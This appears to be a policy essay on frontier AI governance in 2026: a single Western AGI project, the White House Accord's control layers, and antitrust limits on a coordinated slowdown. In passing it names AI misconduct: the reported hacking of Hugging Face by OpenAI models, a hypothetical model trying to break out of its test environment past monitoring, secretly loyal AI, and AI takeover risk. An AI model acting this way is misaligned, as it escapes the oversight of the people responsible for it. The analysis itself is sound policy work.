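| What the lab had | How long it was alone | Use of the time for defence |
|---|---|---|
| Google's transformer | Google published it about three weeks after applying for a patent | None |
| OpenAI's first reasoning model | About four months | Little sign of any |
| Mythos Preview's cyber skills | Some months; open-weight models usually take 4 to 7 | Partners strengthened their own systems |
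| The secret cryptography findings | Unknown, but two labs found weaknesses separately | Warnings to the government, and faster replacement of old encryption |

Labs used the time that exclusive control gave them for defence when they had found a specific danger and could tell particular people how to protect themselves. A general lead in making better models has no such obvious use, and labs have mostly used theirs to build the next model.

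Even a well-used lead may be too short. Anthropic and OpenAI had expected to take several years to replace the older encryption in their own systems, and now plan to finish in the first half of 2027. That could be almost seven months after their statement, as long as the highest current estimate of how far open-weight models lag behind in cyber skills. Most hospitals and water companies lack the two companies' excellent engineers and exact knowledge of what they are defending against, so they will probably still be replacing their encryption when other developers' models can find the same weaknesses.

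## Proposals for a single Western AI project

When one American lab holds back a model or a method, another usually catches up within months. Some people therefore propose having only one lab. The government could merge the frontier labs or close all but the best, and the remaining project could take its time over safety without losing to an American rival. But the people running it would have more power than the head of any lab has now, and nobody else would have similar technology to stop them from misusing that power.

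### A new Manhattan Project, an alliance or a narrow training body

In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for "a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. The president might be able to create one without buying any labs. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) points to the Defense Production Act, which lets the government require companies to accept defence contracts and control who gets scarce materials. If the government took most of the advanced chips for its own project, nobody else would have enough to train a leading model. People dispute whether the Act would allow this in practice, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

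In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) thinks outright nationalisation is very unlikely, because buying the companies would cost trillions of dollars and seizing them would start long legal fights. He proposes a partnership between the US government, its allies and the leading companies, modelled on the F-35 fighter programme, in which allies share the cost and get some access to the result. The partners would order the next generation of AI chips in advance and train one leading model as a pilot. If that went well, they would build a bigger cluster. Chipmakers would then sell their best chips to the partnership first, and perhaps to nobody else for a time, which would give the remaining private and national projects good reason to join.

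Belfield ranks the alternatives on seven properties, with 1 as the best:

| Property | Private labs | National project | Allied partnership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Secure against theft | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Safe | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Avoids harmful racing | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Peaceful | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Hard to misuse | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Feasible | 1 | 2 | 3 |

These rankings are his own judgements, and several depend on the assumption that allies would restrain Washington. Yet he expects that the US government would make the final decisions and that allies could complain or leave. Britain was in a similar position during the Manhattan Project, and the United States shut it out afterwards. Today's allies have more to bargain with, since the Netherlands has ASML and Taiwan has TSMC.

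A narrower proposal would centralise only pre-training, the long and expensive first stage in which a model learns from a huge amount of data. One body would pre-train the largest models and test them for catastrophic dangers. Half a dozen or more private companies would then adapt the models for particular uses and sell access to them. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson doubt that the West should centralise, but in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) they suggest a body of this kind to limit the harm if it does.

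### Racing at home and with China

A single project would have no Western competitor to beat, although teams inside it might still compete with one another. Hadshar and Davidson think the safety gain could be smaller than it looks, because a government could also regulate several labs to stop them from cutting corners. Competition sometimes helps safety, because labs look for faults in their rivals' models and publish safety research partly to seem more responsible. Customers may also prefer safer systems, but only if they can tell which ones are safer. They will notice a model that deletes their files, but probably not one that misbehaves only in situations nobody has tested.

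The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. Pooling American chips would probably speed up American work. The five American developers in Epoch AI's estimates for December 2025 were together using about 3.6 times as much computing power as OpenAI alone. But a large government project would probably be more bureaucratic, and fewer independent teams would mean fewer new ideas. China might respond by pooling its own chips. The table uses invented dates to show how much this matters:

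| | US reaches AGI after | China reaches AGI after | American lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several American labs | 24 months | 30 months | 6 months |
| One project with pooled chips | 18 months | 30 months | 12 months |
| China pools its chips too | 18 months | 24 months | 6 months |
| Bureaucracy also costs the US 4 months | 22 months | 24 months | 2 months |

In the second row, the United States still has only 30 months before China arrives, as it did with several labs, but it can spend 12 of those months, instead of 6, studying a system that is nearly finished or already working. Hadshar and Davidson think safety work is especially valuable between human-level AI and superintelligence, so this could be a good trade. But if China speeds up, the United States loses 6 months of the total and may gain nothing in return.

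China may have too few chips to speed up much, which makes the second row more plausible. But the Soviet crash programme after Hiroshima is a reason to expect a strong response from China anyway. Hadshar and Davidson add that China might try to slow the American project, for example by blockading Taiwan. Even a long lead might not result in a pause, because politicians who had created a project to beat China would find it hard to justify stopping it while it was ahead.

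### Who would control the project

At present, an AI lab that misuses its models has rivals with the skill to notice and a commercial reason to publicize it. A single project would remove those rivals. It would also have less reason to sell its best model, since it could keep the model for itself without losing customers to a competitor. The project's capabilities could then move far ahead of the rest of the world's.

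The project would also be closer to the government. There is only one president, as Hadshar and Davidson point out, and the White House could supervise one project much more closely than five. This would help a president who wanted to prevent an accident, but also one who wanted to stay in office illegally. A would-be dictator normally needs thousands of soldiers and officials, some of whom may refuse to cooperate. AI systems doing the same work might not refuse, especially if someone had trained them to have a secret loyalty, which is a hidden tendency to serve a small group. Experts at other labs might find such a loyalty, but a single project would leave fewer outsiders able to look for it. However, if several labs were racing, the head of one could use the rush as an excuse to skip the checks that would reveal a secret loyalty.

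The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is a small example of the independence that a merger could end. In May 2026 the two were in court over whether the Defense Department could label the company a supply-chain risk, according to Claims Journal's *Google, Microsoft to Give US Agency Early Access to AI Models* (2026). President Trump and Defense Secretary Hegseth had also outlined a six-month period for the government to stop using Anthropic's tools. Anthropic could fight because it had other customers, and the government could threaten to leave because it had other suppliers. If Anthropic had been the government's only AI project, neither side would have had those alternatives.

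A single project would add less to the concentration of power if one lab was going to win anyway. That could happen because training costs keep rising, and because the first lab to automate AI research might pull far ahead of the rest. Hadshar and Davidson accept that rising costs will reduce the number of labs, but not necessarily to one. If AGI earns more than twice what it costs to develop, two labs can split the revenue and both make a profit. To keep a leader from pulling far ahead, Hadshar and Davidson would make it sell cheap access to models nearly as good as its best. The leader might also have to sell rivals the weights (the numbers that store what a model has learned) of any model trained with a tenth as much effective compute as its best.

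### Security against theft

Anyone who steals a model's weights can run it without paying for the training. Belfield uses a five-level security scale from the research organisation RAND, in which only the top two levels protect against determined governments. In 2024 no AI company had reached the third level, which would probably stop criminal gangs. At the top levels, staff might have to accept intrusive background checks, leave their phones outside and work in windowless rooms. Belfield expects such rules to make recruitment harder and research slower, so labs are unlikely to adopt them unless their competitors have to as well.

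A single project would give thieves fewer systems to attack, and the government could help to defend it. Suppose one large project has a 30 percent chance of theft, and three smaller labs, as less attractive targets, each have a 20 percent chance. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of the three labs is robbed is still 49 percent. Each lab would have to cut its risk to about 11 percent for the three together to be as secure as the single project.

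This arithmetic favours centralising, but it holds only if attackers try no harder against a single project. Hadshar and Davidson expect a single project to attract earlier and more serious attacks, because it would show China how much the United States values AGI. They think centralising is more likely to keep the weights from criminals and small countries than from China. They also think the US government could protect several labs by providing security or requiring it. Having several labs also helps if an attacker wants to destroy the work rather than steal it, because a cyberattack or missile strike that stopped a single project could stop all leading Western AI work, including work on safety.

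Hadshar and Davidson tentatively conclude that centralising Western AI development would probably do more harm than good, because it would concentrate power so much. They do not expect it to reduce the risk of AI takeover by much, since they think China would race harder. They stress that they could easily be wrong, for instance if governments fail to regulate competing labs. That possibility looks more serious now than it did in 2024, since the White House Accord is only voluntary. But a government that regulates labs badly may also run a single project badly. Hadshar and Davidson think the difference between good and bad versions of either arrangement matters more than the choice between them.

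### Fewer gambles, or fewer chances to get it right

A careful lab today can stop only its own work, whereas the head of a single project could stop all leading Western work and, with a year's lead, could spend that year studying a dangerous model. In Gan's model, a lone lab is as willing to delay as labs bound by a common rule. This ability to delay is probably the best argument for centralising, at least for people who think nobody yet knows how to control AI much more capable than its makers.

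A related argument is that each project to build such an AI risks catastrophe. Suppose each project has an 80 percent chance of producing an AI that does what its makers intend, and a single failure is enough for a catastrophe. The chance of avoiding catastrophe is then 80 percent with one project but only 51 percent with three, if they succeed or fail independently.

But the same numbers favour having several projects if one success is enough to protect everyone, because the chance that at least one of three succeeds is 99 percent. A lab that learned how to make AI safe could share the method, use its own AI to check the others, or show governments that safe development was possible and they could require it. The best number of projects depends on whether attack is easier than defence. If a badly behaved AI can design a new disease faster than a well-behaved one can help to stop it, fewer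 projects are better, and this seems the more likely case with AI far more capable than people. More projects are better if a failure would be small enough to notice and fix, which seems the more likely case with today's AI.

Neither calculation is reliable if the labs all use similar methods, because they would then tend to fail together. A single project could also try several approaches. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends giving each line of safety research its own team, because nobody knows which will work. But the teams would share leaders, who could cancel an unpopular approach everywhere at once. If the leaders rejected a researcher's idea, the researcher would have no other leading Western lab to take it to.

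A country that has time to make AI safe also won't necessarily use it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that if the United States had a healthy lead, it could "cash in" part of that lead to make AI safe. Rendall and colleagues reply that he assumed Washington would care about safety, and that the Trump administration has shown little concern for whether superintelligence would be under control. They add that an American monopoly might put a dictator in power at home. Removing the rival doesn't guarantee restraint either, since the United States kept adding to its stock of atomic bombs when no other country had any.

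### AI takeover or human takeover

People who agree about all of this can still disagree about a single project because they consider different disasters likely. Suppose that with several labs, the chance of an AI takeover is 10 percent and the chance that a small group uses AI to seize power is 5 percent. If a single project cuts the first risk to 7 percent but doubles the second to 10 percent, the total rises from 15 to 17 percent, and centralising would be a mistake.

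Someone who puts the chance of AI takeover at 40 percent will reach the opposite conclusion from the same assumptions. That risk falls to 28 percent, and the combined risk of AI takeover and human dictatorship falls from 45 to 38 percent. The break-even point is an AI takeover risk of about 17 percent, or about 8 percent for someone who considers AI takeover twice as bad as human dictatorship, perhaps because it could mean extinction.

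Hadshar and Davidson put the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI (AI with goals its makers did not intend) below 10 percent. This helps explain their conclusion, although they say they have not modelled the trade-off. Their doubt that centralising would reduce the risk of AI takeover at all matters just as much. If a single project makes China race harder without reducing the risk of takeover, centralising is a mistake however large that risk is. A supporter of a single project therefore has to believe both that the danger from AI is large and that one project would reduce it substantially.

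### Whether safeguards would hold

A body with a mandate only to pre-train and test models could not sell products, charge monopoly prices or spend its profits on lobbying. The 1956 settlement limited AT&T in a similar way, but AT&T could not have overpowered a court. The training body would have the most capable models before anyone else, and in the fuller version of the plan it would also use them to do AI research. It could withhold its best model, or cut off access for a company that criticised it.

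This design would also leave part of the race in place, because companies would still compete to get more out of the same base model, for example by training it to reason for longer, as OpenAI did with o1. If the body sent companies the weights, thieves could steal them from more places. If it kept the weights and sold only access, the companies would depend on it completely.

The most detailed plan for shared governance is William MacAskill's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (Forethought, 2026). He models the project on Intelsat, through which countries jointly ran communications satellites. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, and members would ban frontier training outside the project. The United States would have 52 percent of the votes, enough to win most decisions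 alone. Major decisions, such as whether to release a model or what goals to give it, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders. The United States, or any four other founders, could therefore block a major decision.

MacAskill also wants physical protection against an American takeover of the project. If this proves technically possible, the members would split the encrypted weights so that nobody could unlock them without six of the nine founders. Every founder's leaders would have access to kill switches for the data centres. But half of the data centres would be in the United States, and a model's weights have to be unlocked before it can run, so American officials might be able to copy them at that point. If one country could use a kill switch alone, it could threaten to shut everything down whenever it lost a vote.

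MacAskill tentatively thinks such a project is feasible and desirable, though he worries about bureaucracy and abuse of power. His plan would bring AGI sooner, because the members would pay for training runs perhaps 3 or 10 times larger than anyone would otherwise attempt. He accepts this because the project would be better able to stop and start development later. It is hard to see why the United States would agree to so many limits while it is ahead. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* suggests that it might agree because it needs its allies more for AGI than it did for satellites. For example, the Netherlands and Japan could threaten to withhold chipmaking equipment, although they depend on the United States for defence.

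**Divided functions.** Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether to centralise, but describes how to make a government project less dangerous:

- Congress would create a board of technical experts with the legal power to block a new training run.
- The people who estimate the risk of catastrophe would work separately from those responsible for reducing it.
- Both technical staff and leaders could call an emergency pause.
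- Staff would report at regular intervals, after each large increase in compute, and whenever a model showed one of a list of dangerous abilities.
- An employee who disagreed about safety could have someone else argue the case, so that the employee stayed anonymous.

Urgent warnings would have their own channel, like the one that American intelligence agencies set up in 1959. In its first year, that system cut the time for critical intelligence to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

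These measures would help honest leaders who might otherwise miss a warning. They offer less protection against leaders who ignore the warning or want the power for themselves. A president could put loyal people on the board, and Congress might not learn what the project could do until it was too late. Competing labs check one another partly because their survival depends on it, whereas officials can change the rules of a single project. Hadshar and Davidson have not seen a convincing account of what would make a project obey its checks and balances once it was powerful enough to ignore them. The founders' kill switches come closest to providing one, since they don't depend on the American government policing itself.

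### What governments have done by December 2026

The US government has become more involved with the AI labs in 2026 while leaving them separate. In May, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let officials test their new models before release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). The White House also opposed Anthropic's plan to give more people access to Mythos, a model the government did not own.

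An executive order of 2 June then set up a wider framework for early access. Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026) describes the framework as voluntary and says the National Security Agency plays a central part in it. Morgan Lewis' *Executive Order Promotes Public-Private Cooperation on AI Innovation and Security* (2026) adds that the order directs agencies to use advanced AI in cybersecurity. Robles's *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (2026) reports that when the White House announced its accord with the companies in September, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with them instead of regulating them.

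Some of the government's other programmes sound more like a national project, though none of the measures described here merges the labs or forbids anyone else to train a frontier model. The Genesis Mission, which began in November 2025, brings together 15 federal agencies, companies, universities and the national laboratories to use AI in science. On its website *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, the government declares that America is in a race and intends to win it. On 4 October 2026 President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal work and keep the country ahead, according to ABC News. Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, reports that the director of national intelligence leads it and that the vice president and the treasury secretary are members.

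Public ownership is now also a subject of political debate. Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize* (2026) accuses Republicans of hypocrisy for supporting federal stakes in private companies. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, Ackerman (2026) argues for public ownership because he thinks AI is too dangerous to leave to oligarchs. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) opposes government control and describes such calls as a familiar reaction to powerful new technology. But public ownership need not end a race. If a government bought a tenth of every frontier lab, the labs would still compete, and the government would earn more if they grew faster.

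## Proposals that the leading labs slow down together

The leading AI labs could also slow down without merging, by agreeing on a common pace. In Gan's model, a common rule slows the race as much as a monopoly does. Each lab would keep its own models, staff and customers, but a small group acting together would control how fast the frontier moved. In September 2026 the heads of several leading American labs publicly supported the idea. By December their companies had agreed to outside audits but had not agreed to slow down.

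### From Anthropic's call to the September debate

On 4 June 2026 Anthropic became the first frontier lab to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. By then its model Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the company's code. Anthropic was worried about recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and builds its own successor without human help. It feared that small faults in today's models might get worse and harder to understand as each model built the next.

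Anthropic did not offer to stop alone, because it thought this would only change which lab was in front. According to Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Anthropic's conditions were that several well-resourced labs, in more than one country, would have to stop on the same terms and be able to check that the others had stopped. The labs would also need to agree in advance on what would trigger a pause, what would end it and who would decide.

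Employees of competing labs made a related appeal in "Pacing the Frontier", a statement dated 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked into Hugging Face. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development. They did not ask any company to slow down yet. akrolsmir's copy of *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) lists 1,134 signatories on the first day, 267 of them anonymous.

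A day later, more than 1,200 people had signed, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026). They included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety and alignment. Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates* also lists OpenAI's chief research officer and Anthropic's chief science officer. So some of the signatories had a large say in how fast their own labs go.

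In early September the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws went further and called on the labs to set up a mutually agreed pacing framework immediately, in a letter on the New York State Assembly website (2026).

Amodei published an essay on 12 September urging the whole industry to slow down. The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* (2026) describes the replies that day. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to adopt Amodei's idea of "independent evaluators with employee-like access". Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought the direction was correct but the details needed work.

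Amodei also asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", because antitrust law limits what competitors may agree on. Altman answered that OpenAI did not need to wait for a waiver. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that President Trump rejected the calls for regulation.

### What the White House Accord limits

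On 29 September Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI business and Nvidia. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI in general. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the two-page document, which asks companies that train and deploy frontier models to set up four layers of control:

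1. Internal controls monitor each model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, and keep it from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls too.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the whole arrangement and receives everyone's reports.

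None of the four layers limits how many chips a lab may use for training, how much research it may hand over to AI, or how soon it may release a model, and none sets a level of danger at which a lab has to stop. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." For example, if an auditor found that a lab's monitoring missed half of a model's attempts to break out of its test environment, the board committee would have to get the monitoring fixed, but the lab could keep training the model in the meantime.

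The accord creates no legal duties, although Trump called it morally binding. It also had no dates until the companies met the administration's AI task force on 3 December. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, reports that each company now has until the end of the year to form its internal team and hire an outside auditor, with no penalty for being late. The companies also set January dates for control standards and board reviews, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. They will therefore hire auditors before agreeing on the standards, so the first audits may vary a lot.

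The accord could still make a slowdown easier later, because a pacing agreement would need outside auditors who know how a lab works. The signatories also promised to meet regularly to work on safety standards and accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

### Why an agreement to slow down may be illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". Felstead explains that courts judge most agreements between competitors by the rule of reason, weighing the benefits for competition against the harm. A few kinds, including price-fixing and agreements to limit output, are illegal per se, so a court condemns them without hearing any justification. Limiting output has the same effect as price-fixing, because customers pay more if three cement makers each agree to close a kiln. Rival labs that promise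 one another not to develop or release better models are, on the face of it, limiting output.

Much depends on the design. Alaga and Schuett (2023), in *Coordinated Pausing*, propose that labs test their models for dangerous abilities. When a model fails, its developer pauses and tells the other labs, which pause work on similar models until somebody has investigated the danger and dealt with it. The idea has support among specialists. In a survey of 51 experts that the paper cites, 93 percent agreed that labs should pause if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities. Felstead's analysis of the different versions, with his suggestion of a statute added, comes out roughly like this:

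| Design | Why a lab would stop | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | It decides for itself, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Separate contracts with a shared auditor | The auditor's tests trigger the pause | Moderate, because one lab's failed test still stops the others |
| Formal agreement among the labs | It has promised its competitors | High, because a court might treat it as illegal per se |
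| Act of Congress | The law requires it | Very low, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy |

Firm commitments, inspections and penalties for cheating would make a pact more likely to hold, but they are also the evidence a plaintiff needs to prove that the labs had an agreement.

A limit on the pace of research differs from an ordinary limit on prices or output. Each lab could still charge what it liked and sell as much as it could of the models it already had. A lab that moved 300,000 of its million chips from research to serving customers would have more of today's AI to sell, and prices might fall. But customers would lose the better model they would otherwise have had next year.

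Antitrust law protects competition to invent things as well as competition on price, so a pact to slow development may be illegal even if it doesn't fix prices. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of conspiring to hold back the development of pollution controls. The case ended in a settlement, so no court decided whether they had done it. The labs would argue that they were delaying a dangerous technology, not a remedy like the one the carmakers allegedly held back, but a court that applied the per se rule would not consider that argument.

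Under the rule of reason, the labs could at least try to justify their agreement, though a court might not accept safety as a justification. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act, which is based on the assumption that competition is good for people. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with AI labs, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who never bought anything from them. But he thinks a lab's lawyers would worry about years of litigation and triple damages whether or not the lab would eventually win.

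That worry is already realistic. On 18 September four paying AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on behalf of subscribers nationwide. According to Huamani, they argue that the companies made an illegal agreement, largely through the public exchange of 12 September. They do not object to a lab slowing down on its own. A post saying "Dario is right" is thin evidence of an agreement, and the companies had not visibly slowed down.

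### Proposed safe harbours

The CATS Act, a bill from Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks, would give AI companies a safe harbour, meaning protection from antitrust liability, when they share information about threats and work together on standards and benchmarks. The Office of Senator Banks (2026) lists Google among the bill's supporters. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reports that senators also tried to add a narrow exemption for AI companies to the annual defence bill. Permission to share threat information is useful, but it would not allow labs to agree on how fast to train the next model.

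The companies have also asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The request has found little support. Senator Josh Hawley said at a hearing that there was "no world" in which he would let such powerful companies collaborate. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson doubts the sincerity of companies that ask for more regulation while seeking antitrust exemptions, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*.

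Most of the antitrust experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also oppose an exemption. One points to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards and calling them safety measures. But many would welcome agency guidance, such as business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells a company whether it intends to challenge a plan. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, thinks existing law already leaves the labs more room for joint safety work than the argument over a waiver suggests.

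Guidance would probably be enough for shared tests and warnings. It protects a slowdown less well, because a letter from the Justice Department does not stop a state attorney general or a group of customers from suing.

### Would a slowdown protect the leaders?

Allyn (2026), in *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*, reports for NPR that critics expect a slowdown to consolidate the frontier labs' power just as many others are trying to catch up. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption "a ruse" and propose another way to structure safety talks until Washington has better leadership. The Trump administration makes much the same accusation by calling the request "moat-digging", since a moat in business is anything that keeps competitors out.

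The leading labs could gain from a freeze. They already have the best models and most of the customers, so it would let them keep collecting revenue while spending less on the next model. They could use the savings to buy smaller firms. They could also base safety standards on their own methods. Companies that meet regularly to discuss research may also start discussing prices.

The form of the limit affects whether newcomers can catch up with the leading labs. Suppose a pact lets every lab add 50 percent to its computing power each year. A lab with a million chips can add 500,000, but a newcomer with 10,000 can add only 5,000, so the newcomer falls further behind every year and can never catch up. If the pact instead sets a ceiling on the size of a training run, the newcomer can grow as fast as it likes until it reaches the same ceiling as everyone else.

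A ceiling that only the leaders have reached would help the followers, who could keep improving while the leaders waited. The objection that a joint slowdown would entrench the leaders is therefore more convincing against a growth limit, or against a pact whose members also get the government to keep chips or licences from everyone else. Even a ceiling would give the leaders some protection, though, because a small firm with a better method could catch up with them but not overtake them.

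The labs' best reply is that no lab acting alone can resist the pressure to hurry. "Pacing the Frontier" describes "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down unilaterally. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with catastrophic risks from technology, asked all labs to pause large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed its letter, but no lab paused. Gan's estimates suggest that one lab's restraint achieves only about a quarter of what a common rule would.

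The pressure has probably grown since 2023. Mills (2026) reports in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* that OpenAI and Anthropic are preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations in the trillions, which they have to justify with better and better models. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, says the companies should stop using their enormous computing power to improve their models.

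The labs may sincerely want to slow down while also wanting to keep their position. Both motives lead to the same request, so it makes more sense to judge a pact by its terms than by the labs' sincerity. A lab that mainly wants safety should be willing to accept published terms, a ceiling that leaves room for newcomers, and an outside body that can punish it.

### What could make the pact fail

A pact would give every member a reason to cheat. If two labs slow down and the third secretly does not, the third may win the whole prize. The other two couldn't rely on the courts to punish it, because courts generally refuse to enforce illegal agreements.

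Very large training runs would be the easiest to inspect because they need tens of thousands of chips and large amounts of electricity. It is harder to tell what the chips are doing. The same processors can answer customers' questions at one time and run experiments at another, and a researcher who finds a better algorithm may need only a few of them. Mills adds that labs now run thousands of partly autonomous AI agents, whose work is extremely difficult to audit as it happens.

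Inspectors would not need to catch every violation if they looked often enough. A secret project that inspectors have a 10 percent chance of finding each month has a 53 percent chance of surviving for six months. If the monthly chance is 30 percent, the project's chance of surviving falls to 12 percent. Evaluators with an employee's access could get much closer to a 30 percent monthly chance than visitors who see only what the lab shows them, and employees who report cheating would help too. But other people also have to trust the evaluators, and Mills reports doubts about some of them because of their close ties to the industry and shared funders.

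Firms outside the pact are a bigger problem. Amazon, which makes the best American open-weight model by Raschka's measure, is not one of the six companies that signed the White House Accord. The best Chinese open-weight model was about three months behind the leader in early December. If the American labs stopped for a year and the Chinese developers kept their present pace, the Chinese would catch up in about three months and end the year about nine months ahead. If the American labs slowed to half speed instead, they would stay ahead for about six months.

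The Chinese developers would probably slow down somewhat too, because they would have fewer new American models to distil. But a pact among American labs alone probably can't last much longer than their lead, which is why Anthropic wanted labs in several countries to take part.

A few months could be enough to investigate one dangerous ability found in testing, but not to work out how to control AI systems that design their own successors. A longer slowdown would need China's agreement, and Chinese officials would want to inspect American data centres too. The signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" asked for the tools needed for such inspections, which they believe the world does not yet have.

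Even then, models that anyone can download would remain a problem. A new agreement could stop developers from releasing more of them, but people would keep improving the ones already on their own computers.

### A private pact or a public rule

A government could set the same limit by law, which Felstead considers the cleanest solution. If Congress required every developer to stop at a given level of danger, the antitrust problem would largely disappear, and the rule would bind firms that never wanted to join a pact. A lab could not leave when the limit became inconvenient, and officials could fine a lab that cheated. A newcomer would only need to meet the same conditions as everyone else, whereas under a private pact it might need the approval of the companies it hoped to beat.

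Public rules can protect large companies too. If the required tests cost $20 million, a lab with billions in revenue can easily afford them, but a start-up with $40 million would have to spend half its money. Applying the rule only to training runs above a certain size would avoid most of this problem. The largest companies can also lobby over where that threshold is set. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife gave a combined $25 million to a pro-Trump political committee in 2025, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

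The other weakness of legislation is that it is slow. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. This slowness may be why even the state lawmakers asked the labs to agree among themselves first. An American law would also do nothing to slow Chinese labs without a treaty.

In the meantime, Congress could offer a waiver that expires after a year or two and covers only discussions of dangerous research held with a government official present. Congress could also require the labs to publish any agreements they reached and to admit any developer willing to accept the terms, much as the aircraft pool of 1917 was open to any "responsible" manufacturer. These conditions would remove some of the critics' reasons for suspicion, though Hawley would presumably still vote against the waiver.

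Many of the objections to a private pact do not apply to a law. The subscribers who sued the labs say they do not object to companies asking for regulation, and one of the Chamber's antitrust experts prefers regulation to an exemption. The public may also be open to a law, since 55 percent of Americans in a September Reuters/Ipsos poll thought it would be good to slow AI development. But Trump has repeatedly said he will not slow AI down, so such a federal law looks unlikely while he is president.
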